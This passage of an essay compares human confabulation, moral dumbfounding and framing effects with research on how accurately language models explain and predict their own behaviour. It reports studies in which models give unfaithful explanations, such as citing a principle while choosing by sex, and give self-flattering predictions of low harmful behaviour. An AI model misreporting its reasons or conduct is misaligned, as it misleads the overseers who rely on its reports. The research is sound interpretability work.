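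This is consistent with the stockings experiment, because Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that, unlike position on a table, most people would accept as reasons for a choice. They also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The shoppers weren't told to do this, and they had little to base a preference on. *People confabulate with high confidence* links confident confabulation to decisions with weak internal support, but accepts that people have reasonable access to what drives some of their other decisions.

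In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 choosers, such as a Macbeth who is buying a flat, and randomly set how much weight each gave to five features of the options. Macbeth was therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then trained the models on 50 choices by each chooser without showing them the weights.

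The models learned to choose much as the invented characters would. In separate conversations that included none of these choices, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The trained GPT-4o's stated weights correlated at .54 with the weights estimated from its choices. For the original GPT-4o, which had not been trained on the examples, the correlation was only .10, so general knowledge of what people like in a flat can't explain the result.

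Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report weights, using the correct weights of 50 choosers, and tested them on the other 50. GPT-4o's correlation rose to .74. The training also helped with 100 new choosers for whom the model had learned no special preferences, so it had to rely on its own ideas of what they would want.

| Who reported, and about what | How the researchers calculated the correlation | Before training in reporting | After |
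|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing homes (Morris and colleagues) | For each person, then averaged | .80 and .86 | Not tested |
| People choosing films (Morris and colleagues) | For each person, then averaged | .57 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o, learned preferences (Plunkett and colleagues) | Across all choosers at once | .54 | .74 |
| GPT-4o, its own assumptions about new choosers (Plunkett and colleagues) | Across all choosers at once | .46 | .71 |

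Plunkett and colleagues suggest that trained models report their weights about as accurately as people do, but the figures aren't fully comparable. An average of individual correlations can differ a lot from a single correlation across everyone's weights. Morris and colleagues also calculated the overall relationship between stated and estimated weights, allowing for differences between people and attributes, and got .65 and .74 for homes and .52 for films. These figures may be fairer to compare with GPT-4o's, although the calculations still differ.

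The tasks also differed. People reported their own preferences after making 100 choices that they could remember, while GPT-4o played characters and had no record of what it had chosen. But GPT-4o's higher figures came after researchers trained it on correct reports, and the people had no such training. The results still show that a model can sometimes report influences on its choices that it would be unlikely to guess.

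Even much newer models don't always answer direct questions about their own behavior accurately. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models whether changing a question would change their answer. In one case, they added a short misleading statement to a simple arithmetic problem. GPT-5.5 then gave the wrong answer in nine of ten attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. When shown both versions and asked whether their answer would differ, both models said no.

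This resembles the confidence of people who missed every swapped face but believed they would have noticed. But this is only one case, and models did somewhat better across the whole test. Zeng and colleagues compared each model with a simple rule based on its overall behaviour. For example, a model that changes its answer only 5% of the time can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change, which requires no insight into any particular case. Models were only slightly more accurate than such rules.

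### Predicting behaviour from an explanation

An explanation can also be useful without naming every influence. If Ruth's colleague reads that the model gives weight to experience, he may predict its next recommendation correctly without learning how sex affects it. Mayne and colleagues propose measuring an explanation's faithfulness by how much it helps with such predictions.

In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether he has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the description and the answer, then predicts what the first model would say about a similar patient who differs in one or two details. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

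gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them, it gains 9 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 30%. A score of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they misled the predictor.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Averaged across five predictors, every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes.

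Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

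As in Ruth's case, the explanation seems to give a respectable principle in place of a preference about sex. But this wasn't typical of the misleading explanations. In the income-prediction task, for example, explanations misled predictors more often when the second person's education or occupation differed, but not when their sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly had difficulty describing how they used relevant details, rather than hiding social bias.

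The predictors may also have improved because any sensible explanation for an answer could help, whether or not it was faithful. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and by between 1.7 and 3 points for the other families. So a model's own explanations contained extra information about its behaviour, but most of the benefit came from having any competent explanation.

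Even this extra information may describe the cause incorrectly. Suppose a model bases its diagnoses on age, but its stated reason is blood pressure. Since blood pressure tends to rise with age, the explanation could still help someone predict the diagnoses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes a similar point about a tool that translates a model's activations into English. The tool is trained to produce descriptions from which another model can reconstruct the activations. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation but still be wrong about what that activation does.

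### Describing one's behaviour in general

Models are much worse at describing how they will behave across many situations, which employers and developers may want to know. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about tendencies such as adding disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests. The models' answers were very consistent across attempts. Contreras then collected 2,500 samples of the models' writing and asked 151 people to rate some of them for the same tendencies.

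The correlation between a model's description of itself and people's ratings averaged only .09, and the uncertainty range included zero. People's ratings agreed moderately well with those of three models acting as judges (.51), so they weren't just noise. People rated caution most reliably, but models' descriptions of their own caution correlated at −.14 with those ratings. Wordiness was a partial exception, at .40, though models that described themselves as wordy didn't clearly write more words.

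Contreras didn't ask the models for their reasons for any particular choice, so the results don't show that they would misreport those reasons. He also didn't test whether each model knew which situations made it more cautious. He compared models with one another, so two models could be ranked in the wrong order simply because they used the questionnaire's scale differently.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, avoided this problem by comparing each model's predictions with its own behaviour in different situations. For example, they measured how often a model abandoned correct answers in different school and university subjects when a user objected, then asked it to predict the rate for each subject. They tested nine kinds of behaviour in small and medium-sized models and in three advanced ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

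When models predicted their own behaviour from a general description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of only .04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to .24. Their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour about as well, at .28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves did better, at .35. The advanced models seemed to understand AI assistants better, but not themselves in particular.

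Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves, predicting rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Zeng and colleagues note that people also make systematically biased predictions about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A developer who asks a model whether it would lie under pressure should therefore put little trust in a reassuring answer.

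These findings fit with the modest advantage that Mayne and colleagues found. Mayne and colleagues' models explained one answer about one case, while Blandfort and Pawar's had to predict how often they would do something over many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that whatever determines a single answer is present in the computation that produces it, so the model might learn to report it. How often the model gives in to users isn't represented in any one computation.

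The results for GPT-4o fit this explanation less well, because a preference about ceiling heights also becomes apparent only over many choices. Perhaps five weights for one character are easier to report than a tendency that depends on hundreds of details. Or perhaps the training that gave GPT-4o its preferences also taught it to describe them correctly, a possibility Plunkett and colleagues allow for. Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its predictions too, but the training also changed the behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it used to act.

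### Whether accuracy requires introspection

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova argues against the common practice of taking accurate reports of one's own state as a sign of introspection when the reports come from language models. One experiment she criticizes, by Comsa and Shanahan, concerned a model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. The model wrote a passage, looked back at it and estimated whether its temperature was high or low. It was often right, and Comsa and Shanahan took this as evidence of an ability like introspection.

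Zakharova compares the model to someone who writes a paragraph about elephants and is then asked how she felt while writing it. She sees that the paragraph is muddled and concludes that she was probably anxious. She may be right, and her anxiety may even have caused the muddle, but she has inferred the anxiety from the text, as any reader could.

Philosophers often hold that a person who introspects can't be wrong about whose state they are reporting. If I feel hungry, I may be wrong about what I'm feeling, but I can't sensibly wonder whether the hungry person is me. A model that judges its sampling temperature from a passage could be wrong about whose temperature it is, because another model might have written the passage. Zakharova concludes that such reports are not introspective, even when they are accurate.

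She also doubts that a language model could introspect at all. In her view, introspection requires a subject that lasts, because it takes time, but the main link between one step of a conversation and the next is a written record that the model rereads. A fictional character's diary can be full of self-examination even though no one is examining himself. She thinks that defining introspection as only monitoring one's own states and using the information makes it trivial, because many systems that clearly don't introspect can do that.

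The elephant example is a strong objection to the temperature experiment. It is weaker against the tests of GPT-4o, which had no record of its choices to examine, and against Lindsey's experiment with planted words, where changing a model's activations changed what it claimed to have meant. Inference from visible text doesn't explain either result well, though neither proves that models introspect. Zakharova's doubts about a lasting subject would remain however accurate the models' reports were.

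Her argument does not settle how much the lack of introspection matters. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people often infer their own reasons as an observer would, but their explanations can still be true and useful. Ruth's employer mainly needs to know whether sex affected her choice, and could learn that as well from an accurate inference as from introspection.

Inference works best for influences that an observer would expect, and an employer can guess those without the model's help. Reports are most valuable when they reveal something surprising, such as that a name influenced a recommendation or that an irrelevant sentence would change the model's answer to an arithmetic problem. To report such influences, the model would need either some access to how it reached its answer or a record of how its answers change when the details change.

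## Moral dumbfounding: keeping a verdict without a reason

In the experiments discussed so far, people and models nearly always gave an explanation, even when it was wrong. A morally dumbfounded person keeps a moral verdict while admitting that she cannot give a reason for it. She doesn't claim a grounding she lacks, as a confabulator does, so what she says about herself may be accurate.

Dumbfounding therefore looks like a more serious failure than confabulation or choice blindness, which mostly cast doubt on how people explain their choices. A dumbfounded person seems to keep her verdict even after seeing every reason for it fail, which would be a fault in how she responds to reasons.

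### The original interviews

The best-known evidence comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), a report from Lund University's psychology department based on interviews with about 30 students at the University of Virginia. No journal reviewed it, and psychologists usually call it unpublished.

In their most famous story, Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister on holiday in France, decide to have sex. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. In another story, a woman cooks and eats a piece of a donated corpse. The researchers wrote both stories so that nobody was harmed.

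Two further tasks provoked reluctance without raising a moral question. In one, the experimenter dipped a sterilised cockroach in juice and invited students to drink it. In the other, the experimenter offered them two dollars to sign a note that sold their soul, though the note was marked as not binding. For comparison, the students also discussed whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, a dilemma the researchers expected to encourage reasoning.

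The interviewer asked the student for a verdict and a reason, then argued against whatever she said. If she objected that the siblings' act was disgusting, he replied that this didn't make it wrong. Afterwards, she rated how confused and how confident she felt, and how much she had relied on her gut feelings.

The researchers counted "unsupported declarations", such as "It's just wrong to do that!", and admissions by students that they couldn't explain their verdict. Twenty-three students made 38 of these admissions about Julie and Mark, while only two students made one about Heinz. The share of students who thought it was OK for the siblings to have sex rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end, so the arguments changed a few students' minds, but about two thirds still disapproved.

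Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, used the story of Julie and Mark to challenge the view that people reach moral verdicts by reasoning. He proposed that a quick intuition, here a flash of revulsion, usually produces the verdict, and that people then reason to defend it. On this view, the students ran out of reasons because reasons had not produced their verdict. Haidt allowed that other people's arguments can change someone's mind by prompting new intuitions, so even on his theory, reasons can affect moral verdicts.

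### Did the students have reasons?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, begin their critique with an example. Cassie eats only dolphin-free tuna. Her colleague Bernie offers her a can without the label and assures her that he has researched the brand and it is safe for dolphins, but she still refuses. Her refusal is unreasonable if she fully trusts his research and has no other objection, but it makes sense if she privately doubts his research.

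Royzman and colleagues suspected that the students were like a doubtful Cassie. They asked 24 other students to rate how believable parts of Julie and Mark's story were, from 0 to 100. These students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average). They doubted that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that neither the siblings nor anyone close to them would suffer (20).

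To test whether the interviewer's arguments would remove these doubts, the researchers interviewed 28 more students, 21 of whom disapproved of the act. These students picked their reasons from a printed list and could add their own. The interviewer then told them to take it as given that no harm had occurred or would occur, and asked again. Nobody who heard this changed their verdict, but most dropped reasons they had given. At some point in the interview, 15 of the 21 chose a statement that they had no strong reason but felt the act was wrong.

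These students showed every outward sign of being dumbfounded. Yet when the interviewer asked what they actually believed, all 21 said they couldn't accept that the act would have no bad consequences. When he pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

Some of the reasons they dropped were still good ones. Twelve had said that the act could have harmed the siblings emotionally, and that risk counts against the act even if no harm followed. A drunk driver who gets home safely was still wrong to drive. The original interviewer's reply about disgust has a similar problem. Haidt later helped develop Moral Foundations Theory, which counts purity among people's basic moral concerns, along with others such as care and fairness. By that theory, a student who called the act disgusting may have been giving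 her reason.

In their last study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason left for their verdict. They surveyed 53 students over several weeks and identified 14 who accepted that the siblings' act was harmless and held that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Ten of them thought the act was OK, and the researchers interviewed the other four. One had meant only that society disapproves of the act. One changed her verdict when she saw the inconsistency, and another gave up the principle that harmless acts are acceptable. The fourth kept both the principle and the verdict, and Royzman and colleagues counted him as the only dumbfounded person among the 53.

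This figure shows that pure dumbfounding is rare with this story, but it doesn't show that people who lack reasons give up their verdicts. Only a handful of people disapproved and had no reason left, too few to estimate how often such people give up their verdicts. Still, two of them revised something once they noticed the conflict, as people who respond to reasons should.

The students may also have inferred that the act would cause harm because they already condemned it. Royzman and colleagues accept that this probably happens, but they see no sign that the beliefs were insincere. In the surveys, doubts about the siblings' relationship predicted disapproval, and disgust no longer predicted it once the researchers controlled for those doubts. That fits their account, but a correlation can't establish whether the doubt or the disapproval came first.

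### Replies and replications

The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* also object that Royzman and colleagues never compared harmless taboo acts with dilemmas involving harm, although the original study predicted more dumbfounding over the taboo acts. Cillian McHugh and three colleagues made that comparison in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), using two measures, whether people admitted to having no reason and whether they made an unsupported declaration. The taboo stories and the dilemmas involving harm differed clearly in interviews, but less so when people answered on a computer.

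The table shows how much the reported rate depends on the measure.

| Study and task | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Björklund and colleagues, interview about Julie and Mark | Not calling the act OK by the end | 68% |
| Royzman and colleagues, interview | Choosing the statement about having no strong reason | 15 of the 21 who disapproved |
| Royzman and colleagues, surveys and follow-up interviews | Keeping the verdict after checks on beliefs and principles | 1 of 53 |
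| *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, interview with four stories | Admitting to having no reason | 17% |
| The same interview | Making an unsupported declaration | 9% |
| *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, students at a computer | Selecting an admission of having no reason | 20%, or 32% with written unsupported declarations |
| *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, online workers | The same | 16%, or 24% with written unsupported declarations |

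The lower figures in the last two rows are safer to rely on, because an unsupported declaration may be a brief statement of a principle. Royzman and colleagues found that students who wrote things like "Incest is fundamentally wrong" were more likely to believe that breaking a moral norm is wrong even when it harms nobody. Someone who believes this has already given her reason, even if an interviewer insists on one that involves harm.

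McHugh's group replied that people can endorse a reason a researcher supplies without having based their judgment on it. In *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), they asked whether people could state a harm-based reason, agreed with it and applied it consistently in other contexts. Few did all three. Consistency is the most telling test, since someone who condemns Julie and Mark because the act might hurt them should also object to other acts that carry a similar risk. Failing to state the reason tells us less, because the dispute is about whether a person must be able to state a reason in order to have one.

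McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, also found dumbfounding outside the West, in samples from China, from India, and from the Middle East and North Africa. In the Indian and Middle Eastern samples, the trolley problem, in which saving several people means killing one, seemed to produce it most often. That story involves clear harm, so people can apparently struggle to defend a verdict even when obvious reasons are available.

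McHugh (2018), in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, concluded that dumbfounding is real but found only weak evidence in seven studies for two existing explanations of it, including Haidt's, in which a fast intuitive process conflicts with slower reasoning.

### Does a verdict without a stated reason respond to none?

Suppose that some people really do keep a verdict they can't defend. A sceptic might argue as follows:

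1. Dumbfounded people cannot state a reason for their verdict.
2. If someone cannot state a reason for her verdict, she has not based it on one.
3. A verdict that she has not based on a reason does not respond to reasons.
4. So the verdicts of dumbfounded people do not respond to reasons.

Royzman and colleagues' interviews cast doubt on the first premise, since their students had reasons but withheld them. The third premise is too hasty, because a verdict can begin as a gut reaction and still change in response to a good objection, as it did for the student who changed her mind about the siblings. Fischer and Ravizza judge responsiveness to reasons by how the verdict would change if the reasons changed.

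The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is false. In *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested three principles that guide people's moral verdicts. People judge harm worse if it results from an action rather than an omission, if it involves physical contact, and if it is a means to a goal rather than a side effect. When asked to justify their verdicts, participants generally cited the first two principles but not the third.

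For example, suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people. Flipping a switch would send it onto a side track, where a boulder would stop it, but it would kill a man standing in front of the boulder. In a second version, there is no boulder, and the man's body stops the trolley. Someone may think flipping the switch is worse in the second version without being able to say why. Philosophers disagree about whether the difference matters morally. But if her verdicts change whenever whether the man's body stops the trolley changes, they depend on that feature, even if she can't name it.

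Huckleberry Finn is a more extreme case. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck has helped Jim escape from slavery, and he believes that this wrongs Jim's owner. He resolves to turn Jim in. But when two men looking for runaways ask about his companion, Huck says the man is white, and then despises himself for his weakness. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck was moved by a good moral reason. During their time on the raft he had come to see Jim as a person like himself, although he couldn't have put this into words and it contradicted his principles. If someone had asked Huck to justify protecting Jim, he would have done worse than the students, because he could only have given reasons against it.

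Another reader might say that Huck was just squeamish. We can test this by asking what he would do in different circumstances. If he merely couldn't face the scene, he would still turn Jim in by post. Later in the novel he has that chance and writes to Jim's owner, but then he remembers how Jim has treated him and tears up the letter. This supports Arpaly's reading, and the evidence is what Huck does in the second situation, not anything he says to defend what he did in the first.

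Experts also act well on reasons they can't state. The psychologist Gary Klein described a fire officer fighting what looked like a small kitchen fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the room was too hot and too quiet. He felt uneasy and ordered his crew out. Moments later the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. The officer at first credited a sixth sense, and he connected his unease with the heat and the quiet only after he was questioned.

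The officer's intuition had been trained by feedback that many moral intuitions lack. He had seen many fires and found out fairly quickly each time whether he had read the fire correctly. Nobody gets this kind of feedback on Julie and Mark. Someone who feels strongly that they did wrong can't tell from the feeling alone whether it reflects long experience of how families break down or a taboo that would feel just as compelling if it protected nobody.

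An experimenter could learn more by changing the story so that Julie and Mark were separated at birth and will never meet again, which leaves much less of a relationship to damage. If people who condemned the original act mind this version less, their verdict depended on the risk to the relationship, even if they had never mentioned it. If they condemn it just as firmly, they may be applying a rule against incest. Many people would defend such a rule by pointing to its general effects. In Royzman and colleagues' last study, about 70% of those who thought breaking a moral norm was inherently wrong gave its wider consequences as their deeper reason.

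Haidt and Björklund describe a second study, left out of the 2000 report, in which half the participants did a distracting task during the interview. They report that the distraction made dumbfounding more common without changing the verdicts. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* that distraction can make people give fewer reasons, though the results for Julie and Mark were inconclusive. If distraction makes a verdict harder to justify without changing it, then searching for a justification is separate from judging. That supports Haidt's claim that reasoning often comes after the verdict, but it leaves open what the verdict depends on.

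### Models that always have a justification

Language models show nearly the opposite pattern. When asked about a moral dilemma, they usually give several well-ordered principles. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 600 answers from 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, to six dilemmas, among them Heinz and the trolley problem. The researchers asked for an answer directly, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or told the model to answer as a moral philosopher.

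They then had language models grade the justifications on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale. A person appeals to punishment or self-interest at Stages 1 and 2, to other people's expectations or to rules at Stages 3 and 4, and to abstract principles such as human rights at Stages 5 and 6. The graders placed 86% of the tested models' answers at Stages 5 and 6, where Kasat and colleagues put about 20% of human responses. About half of human responses fall at Stage 4, compared with 10% of the tested models' answers.

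The grades barely changed from one dilemma to another. The average ranged from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, and a statistical measure of consistency exceeded 0.90 out of a maximum of 1. Kasat and colleagues conclude that the models did not adapt their reasoning to the problem. They call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral reasoners without the development that normally produces such talk.

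That conclusion is stronger than the grades support. Two arguments can be graded at the same stage and have nothing else in common. A model might say that Heinz should steal the drug because life matters more than property, and that a doctor should tell a patient the truth because she has a right to decide about her own treatment. Both answers would score highly, and each fits its own dilemma. A thoughtful person who always argued from principle would look just as rigid by this measure. Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that developers train models towards the kind of language that Kohlberg's top stages describe, so high scores may be weak evidence about the underlying reasoning.

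Kasat and colleagues also found that some models gave Stage 5 or 6 justifications but chose actions that the researchers considered more typical of Stage 3 or 4. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in large models trained to reason at length. In most models, justification and action broadly agreed.

A model that argues for one action and chooses another has clearly gone wrong. But a mismatch between stages is harder to interpret, because Kohlberg graded people's reasoning and not their choices. The same refusal to steal the drug might come from fear of prison or from a belief that everyone must respect the law. To show incoherence, a researcher would need to find answers in which the stated principle favours the option the model rejected.

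There is a more general reason to be unimpressed by a good justification. Let *R* mean that a verdict responds to reasons, and *J* that the speaker can justify it well. By Bayes' theorem, hearing the justification changes the odds of *R* as follows:

P(*R* | *J*) / P(not *R* | *J*) = [P(*R*) / P(not *R*)] × [P(*J* | *R*) / P(*J* | not *R*)]

If a model can defend whatever verdict it reaches equally well, both probabilities in the last bracket are close to 1, and the odds stay about the same. The firm's model that praised Daniel's experience in one run and his degree in the next gave a respectable justification both times.

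The same reasoning applies to people who can't give a reason. In Royzman and colleagues' interviews, 15 of 21 students said they had no strong reason, though all 21 had beliefs that supported their verdict. Even if everyone who truly lacked a reason said so, they would be only 1.4 times as likely to say it as these students were. So neither an eloquent defense nor the lack of one establishes whether a verdict responds to reasons. To find out, one has to change the facts and see whether the verdict changes. If the drug would only cure a headache, Heinz no longer has a good case for stealing it, and a model that still recommends theft is not weighing life against property, even if it writes that it is.

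In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found distinct patterns of activation for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in 14 open models. The patterns matched how people label moral concerns in online posts, and strengthening or weakening a pattern shifted the models' moral answers in predictable ways. Moral concepts can therefore affect what these models say, which is some reason to think their moral talk isn't empty. But these interventions don't show that the patterns normally decide a model's answers, or that a model gives loyalty, for example, the weight it deserves in a particular case.

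*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that models' pattern for a dilemma partly combined the patterns for the two concerns in conflict, but was mostly specific to the conflict. The study concludes that models represent the tension between the concerns rather than a verdict settled in advance. If so, a model may represent Heinz's choice as hard even when its answer sounds certain.

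### Giving a model the dumbfounding interview

No published study appears to have used the dumbfounding interview itself on a language model. Kasat and colleagues collected justifications but didn't challenge them, so their results don't show how a model behaves once someone has rebutted every reason it gives.

Such a test would need dilemmas like Heinz's for comparison, and new stories, because models' training data surely includes Julie and Mark's story and decades of commentary on what people say about it. Before the interview, the experimenter should ask the model, in separate sessions, whether anyone in the story is harmed and whether harmless acts can be wrong. Royzman and colleagues asked their students these questions four weeks after asking for the verdict, partly so that the answers were less likely to be justifications of it. With a model, a new session is enough to replace that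 delay.

The interviewer would then rebut each reason the model gives, and tell it that "I have no reason" is an acceptable answer. Otherwise, a model trained to be helpful might keep producing reasons simply because someone keeps asking. The rebuttals should be good in some sessions and irrelevant or plainly bad in others. Most of the models that Wu tested abandoned their choices when a user merely disagreed, so a model that drops its verdict after a good argument may only be giving in, and it is if bad arguments work just as well.

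Finally, the experimenter should change the facts that each stated reason depends on and ask for a new verdict. The experimenter should do this in many sessions and ask people the same questions. A model that said "I can't explain it" but changed its verdicts when the morally relevant facts changed would resemble Huck. A model that answered every rebuttal with a new principle and gave the same verdict whatever the facts would be as stubborn as the students but less willing to admit that it was stuck.

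## Framing and other influences that are not reasons

Framing experiments change the wording of a choice rather than the facts, to see whether the verdict changes. Someone who responds only to reasons should make the same choice whatever the wording.

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same outcomes are described differently. Suppose Daniel's former employer writes two versions of a reference letter, one stating that he finished 90% of his projects on time and the other that he finished 10% of them late. If Ruth would hire him after reading the first but reject him after reading the second, the wording changes her decision, even though both letters give her the same information about his work.

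Framing effects are more direct evidence about whether someone responds to reasons than false explanations are. Someone who explains a choice wrongly may still have made it for a good reason. In a framing effect, the wording causes the choice itself, but it doesn't appear to be a normative reason for choosing either way.

### The disease problem

In the most famous example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read about the people each programme would save, and another read about the people who would die.

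| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Chose the certain programme | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% | 28% |
| Loss (155 students) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 22% | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die, so the two versions offer the same programmes. The gamble also saves 200 people on average. Each student read only one version, so none contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

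Tversky and Kahneman explain the effect with prospect theory, on which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. As an illustration, suppose that saving *x* people feels as good as √*x*, and losing *x* people feels as bad as √*x*. Then the certain programme beats the gamble when the students think about gains:

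√200 ≈ 14.1, compared with 1/3 × √600 ≈ 8.2

When they think about losses, the gamble feels less bad:

√400 = 20, compared with 2/3 × √600 ≈ 16.3

The wording matters because it sets the reference point. Students who read about people saved compare the outcomes with 600 deaths, while those who read about people dying compare them with no deaths. In the full theory, people also give losses more weight than gains and misjudge the importance of probabilities.

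Researchers have repeated the experiment many times. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. The framing effect was one of the ten that replicated consistently, though at about half its original size, which would mean a gap of very roughly 30 percentage points instead of 50. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 1998 meta-analysis by Anton Kühberger as showing that framing effects are robust and moderate in size. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists four successful replications of the 1981 article, though not all of them repeated the disease problem itself. One of the four found the effect with both real and hypothetical diseases.

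Another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman gives a more hopeful picture of people's reasoning. They asked 150 people to make two choices at once. In one, 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of $1,000. In the other, 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Most people (73%) made both of these choices, and only 3% made the opposite pair. But the popular pair is worse, as adding up the amounts shows:

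- The popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760.
- The unpopular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750.

When the psychologists showed 86 other people these combined bets, which made the reason for preferring one easy to see, all of them chose the better one. People had almost completely missed that reason when they had to work it out.

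### Whether the wording can be a reason

One way to defend people who show a framing effect is to deny that the two versions offer the same outcomes. The psychologist David Mandel pointed out that readers might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the certain programme is better in the gain version. Joe and Leif (2013) tested this explanation in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, and found that the effect persisted with more precise wording. Mandel's point may excuse some readers of the original problem, but it can't account for the whole effect.

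The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that two descriptions can be logically equivalent and still give a listener different information, because speakers don't choose their words at random. For example, people are more likely to call a cup half empty if it was full before. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore reasonably guess that someone has drunk from it. They call this information leakage.

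Their argument fits Daniel's reference well. An employer who mentions the 10% of projects he finished late, rather than the 90% he finished on time, may be hinting that he was less reliable than his colleagues. Ruth would then have a reason to hesitate. Likewise, a health official who announces that 400 people will die may be suggesting that the programme is poor.

Information leakage requires a speaker who could have chosen other words and a listener who doesn't already know what the choice suggests. Ruth learns nothing from the choice of wording in a reference if she knows that a computer made it at random. An experimenter could tell people that a coin toss decided which version of the disease problem they read. If their choices still depended on the version, they would be reacting to something other than a hint from the speaker.

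The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some framing effects. He thinks it can be rational to value an act differently under two descriptions, even when the chooser knows that both fit the same act. In his example, Macbeth prefers doing his duty to murdering the king, but prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his duty, even though he knows that taking the throne means murdering the king. Each description draws his attention to a different feature of the act, and he has both ambition and loyalty to weigh.

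This defence covers complicated choices in which no single description captures everything that matters. A manager might see making an employee redundant as both saving the firm and breaking a promise, and she would understand her choice less well if she used only one description. The defence doesn't extend easily to the disease problem, which Bermúdez himself treats as a simpler case, where the wording merely triggers caution or risk-taking. The lives saved and the lives lost together make up one total, so someone who has considered both numbers has no new reason to change their choice when the wording changes. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, a reader who notices only one of these numbers has a problem with receptivity.

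In *Acting for Reasons*, Borg (2024) argues more broadly that people typically act for the reasons they have. She is responding to the view that experiments show that people act mostly from habit and intuition, without properly attending to their evidence. In an interview with Mölder (2025), *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, she stressed that people generally respond to reasons, but "not always, and not always properly".

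She argues partly from how well we predict one another, using an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Someone phones to invite her to give a lecture, and she says she will be on the 3 p.m. flight next Thursday. Both of them then turn up at the airport. If one doesn't, the cause is probably the airline or the traffic. This success would be hard to explain if people's beliefs and desires rarely guided what they did.

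Borg also distinguishes between two senses of "heuristic", the kind of mental shortcut that psychologists often use to explain framing effects. If a heuristic is a habit that ignores evidence, someone who uses it isn't responding to reasons. But a heuristic may also be a rule of thumb for deciding on limited evidence, and it can be reasonable to stop looking once one has enough evidence for a good decision, a weaker standard called bounded rationality.

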